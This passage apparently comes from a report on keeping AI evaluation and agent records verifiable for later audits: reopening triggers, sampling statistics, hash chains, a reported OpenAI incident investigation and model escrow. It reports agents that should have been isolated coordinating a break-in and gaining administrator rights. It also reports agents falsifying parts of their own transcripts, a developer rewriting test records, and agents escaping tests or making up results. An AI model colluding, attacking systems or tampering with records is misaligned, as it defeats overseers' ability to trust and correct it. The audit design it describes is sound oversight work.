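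In the conceptual paper *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, which tests no system, Li and Xia (2026) argue that an organisation relying on another's evidence must still be able to check it after a key expires, a service fails or the two organisations fall into dispute. An archive doesn't meet this requirement if its verification software has to contact the developer's server, since the archive can no longer be checked once the developer shuts that server down, possibly in response to the event under investigation.

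The law gives only limited guidance on how long to keep records. The EU's AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, although a 2026 amendment postponed these obligations to December 2027 and August 2028. The rule concerns logs from systems in use, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a refusal test. Six months would also have been too short for the police report in the example. The developer could more sensibly keep the file for as long as it advertises the result, plus a few years for disputes. The file contains harmful replies, so the developer should encrypt it and set a date to destroy it.

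### The procedure

1. Before the test, the developer and the auditor agree which events will reopen the file.
2. When one occurs, the developer stops all deletion.
3. The auditor compares the commitments with an outside copy.
4. The developer opens the records the event points to.
5. The auditor, or an enclave, replays them.
6. The auditor draws a fresh random sample from the records nobody has opened.

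Suitable triggers for reopening archived commitments include a documented harm that would be unlikely if the certified result were correct, a failed certification re-run, an unexplained mismatch between attestations, a stolen signing key and a credible report from an employee. The two sides should agree on the triggers before the test, since a developer under suspicion has an incentive to argue that an event doesn't count. Some triggers will occur by chance. A monthly test of 400 requests with a limit of 22 failures would wrongly reopen an honest developer's commitments in about 6% of years. That seems tolerable, though each reopening reveals more records.

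Companies delete old logs automatically, so somebody must have the authority to freeze deletion at once. The freeze should cover the sealed file, the model snapshot and the live system's logs.

A developer could replace the whole file and compute a new root, so that the records are consistent with each other, or it could present the genuine file from an earlier test. The auditor can detect either substitution by comparing the root with the copy it acknowledged on the day of sealing or with the entry in a transparency log.

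Cankaya separates two kinds of failure when archived data are opened and replayed. If the owner can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the replay gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the workload or the settings, or the equipment may be faulty, so the two sides have to investigate. They should agree on the steps beforehand. Otherwise a cheat can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or an honest owner can be accused over a software bug.

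### Reading the results

The first audit will have opened about 14 of the 200 hacking records by chance, leaving about 186 unopened. Replaying all 200 in an enclave takes about five and a half hours. If the replay detects every false record, it will show whether the hacking results are genuine. Even if it detects only 70% of false records, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one of the four false ones.

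False alarms are a bigger problem. If one honest record in 45 fails, as in Alimoğlu's comparison of meanings, 200 honest records would produce about four false alarms, the same as the number of records the developer falsified. The auditor should therefore use the most exact replay available, even if it used a quicker one in the first audit.

Suppose the auditor finds all four false records among the 200 checked. The auditor chose these records because something had gone wrong with hacking, so they can't represent the rest. Applying their 2% rate to the whole file of 2,000 would give an estimate of 40 false records, ten times too many. For the same reason, if all 200 had been genuine, the auditor would have learned little about the other 1,800.

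The fresh random sample deals with those. Suppose the auditor draws another 143 records from the 1,671 or so that are still closed, and all of them hold up. It can add the roughly 129 records from outside the hacking category that it opened in the first audit, because it chose those at random too and the seal has prevented any changes since. That makes 272 random checks among 1,800 records without a failure. If 19 or more of the 1,800 were false, a result this clean would have less than a 5% chance. The auditor can therefore report four false records among the hacking requests and, with 95% confidence, at most 18 among the others. For the file as a whole, the share of false records lies between

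4 / 2,000 = 0.2% and (4 + 18) / 2,000 = 1.1%

The two results belong on separate lines of the report, because combining them as "4 false records in 472 checked" would give a rate of 0.8% that describes neither group.

### An intact record and an explained one

In *A2A-ForensicTrace* (September 2026), Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi tested how much an investigator can learn from sealed records without access to the live systems. They ran 240 exchanges between AI agents using Google's Agent2Agent protocol. Half contained one of six kinds of suspicious event, such as an agent fetching a web address that its rules forbid or using a skill missing from its public profile. The other half were harmless versions of the same tasks. After each exchange, the system committed to the records and to the links between them, such as which request led to which response, and signed the root of that commitment.

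Using only the hashes and signatures, the verifier confirmed that all 240 files were intact but could not determine what had happened in any of them. When it could read the records but not use the links, it returned "inconclusive" for all 240. With both the records and the links, it classified all 240 correctly and identified the right record in each of the 120 suspicious cases. The complete check took a median of 1.6 milliseconds.

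The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because Alshammari and colleagues designed both the suspicious events and the rules for spotting them. All 20 runs of each version of a task also produced the same action, so the 240 runs amount to something like 12 cases repeated 20 times. They acknowledge that software could work out the links from the records, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone needs to commit to the links separately. The result from the hashes alone is more reliable because it follows from what a hash is. An auditor who confirms the root of the refusal test knows that the file is the one the developer sealed, but must still open the hacking records to learn what they contain.

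The method also can't detect events left out before the seal or false records that agree with one another, because a commitment shows only that a record hasn't changed since it was sealed. The four rewritten refusals will match their hashes, and only the replay can show that they are false.

### Events that nobody recorded

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, November 2026) studies the case in which a record is missing altogether. The system it describes approves or refuses each action an AI agent tries to take, such as issuing a refund, and adds every decision to a chain in which each record includes the hash of the one before. Altering an old record breaks the chain, but losing the newest records only shortens it, and the shorter chain still passes every check.

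Shaw demonstrated this by setting the database to confirm each record before the record was safely on disk, and then crashing the database. Over five runs, the system lost seven decisions that it had already sent to clients, at least one in each run. Every chain still verified, and Shaw found the gaps only by comparing the chains with the clients' notes of the decisions they had received.

The remedy is for the system to record each decision before returning it. Shaw tested this order in 70 runs, most of them with one of 13 kinds of fault, and found every returned decision in the chain. Recording first slowed the system, so one customer could get only about 58 decisions a second before delays became too long. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and assumed an honest operator, so the experiment covers only accidents. A dishonest operator could still delete the latest records before anyone outside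 had a copy of the newest hash.

Recording first can also produce a record of something that never happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests got no answer but still left a decision in the chain, and another 4,548 decisions arrived too late for a client with a two-second limit. An investigator who finds "refund approved" in such a chain can't conclude that anyone paid the refund.

The refusal test is easier to protect because everyone knows it should contain 2,000 records, so a missing one is obvious. Customer requests to a live model and a developer's private tests have no known total, so the best evidence of a missing event usually comes from the other party, such as a customer's log or a bank's record of a payment. If an agent bypasses the recording system, the developer's archive will have no record of what it did, however carefully the archive is sealed.

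### Six days at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the most detailed outside investigation of this kind so far. In August, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

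OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and on a period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI supplied a copy of the agents' main message board, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and free use of its models for the analysis. Nine of its researchers answered questions at some length. The investigators, who took no payment, could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but the report states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted.

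The original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, mainly because of doubts about how complete the transcripts were.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Share of the relevant activity they covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Signs of the intrusion | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Signs of the intrusion | Roughly 30%, by a later estimate |
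| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Mainly any mention of the message board | Over 90% |

The investigators discovered the gap during the second visit, when they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript in its set. OpenAI later found three more. It then checked about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The first 285 transcripts were full of evidence about the attack because OpenAI had selected them for it, but the investigators could not tell from them how much was missing.

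With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had sent them, and six more to a probable author. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. This count alone supports a slightly weaker claim of about 95% or more. The transcripts covered a smaller share of the activity, a little over 90%, because many had short gaps.

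The larger set also revealed that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't rule out further cases.

Several other questions stayed open:

- **Changes to the message board.** OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the period under study. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights that probably made it possible to alter messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely to have affected their data but couldn't exclude it. A hash of the board lodged outside the company on 13 July would have allowed them to detect any later change.
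- **The accuracy of the analysis.** The transcripts were far too long to read, so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team sometimes missed for a while. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.
- **The wider pattern.** The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a series of similar incidents, and what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. One critic complained that the team was far too small and its remit far too narrow.

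The analysis used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. The transcripts would probably fit on an ordinary hard drive, so examining records can cost far more than keeping them.

### Keeping a model that can still run

The investigators also couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking down a model that had just taken part in a break-in is understandable, but it prevented the investigators from testing how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances.

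METR published its views on such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log every such incident and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It has already recorded 44 cases in which large developers' agents acted against users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results, so a company that followed this advice would need its archive fairly often.

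Escrow can keep a model available by having a third party hold a copy under agreed conditions. In a recent proposal, the developer includes a hash of each released model in the model's published name and runs its safety tests in an enclave that keeps complete transcripts. It then deposits an identical copy of the model, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models have overtaken it on every tracked risk. Anyone could then rerun the old tests and compare the results. Until the copy is released, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model had produced particular replies.

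Investigators can't wait until a model is obsolete, so the escrow agreement should also let them run the copy inside an enclave after a trigger, without receiving the weights. The auditor in the hacking case could replay its 200 records this way even if the developer had gone out of business.

A deposited copy is one more target for thieves. Encrypting it helps, but if only the developer holds the key, the developer can block an investigation by refusing to hand it over. Splitting the key among the developer, the escrow holder and a court, so that any two can unlock the copy, would prevent this. The escrow holder should also hash the copy on the day it arrives and replay a few sealed records on it, while the developer can still replace it if it doesn't run.
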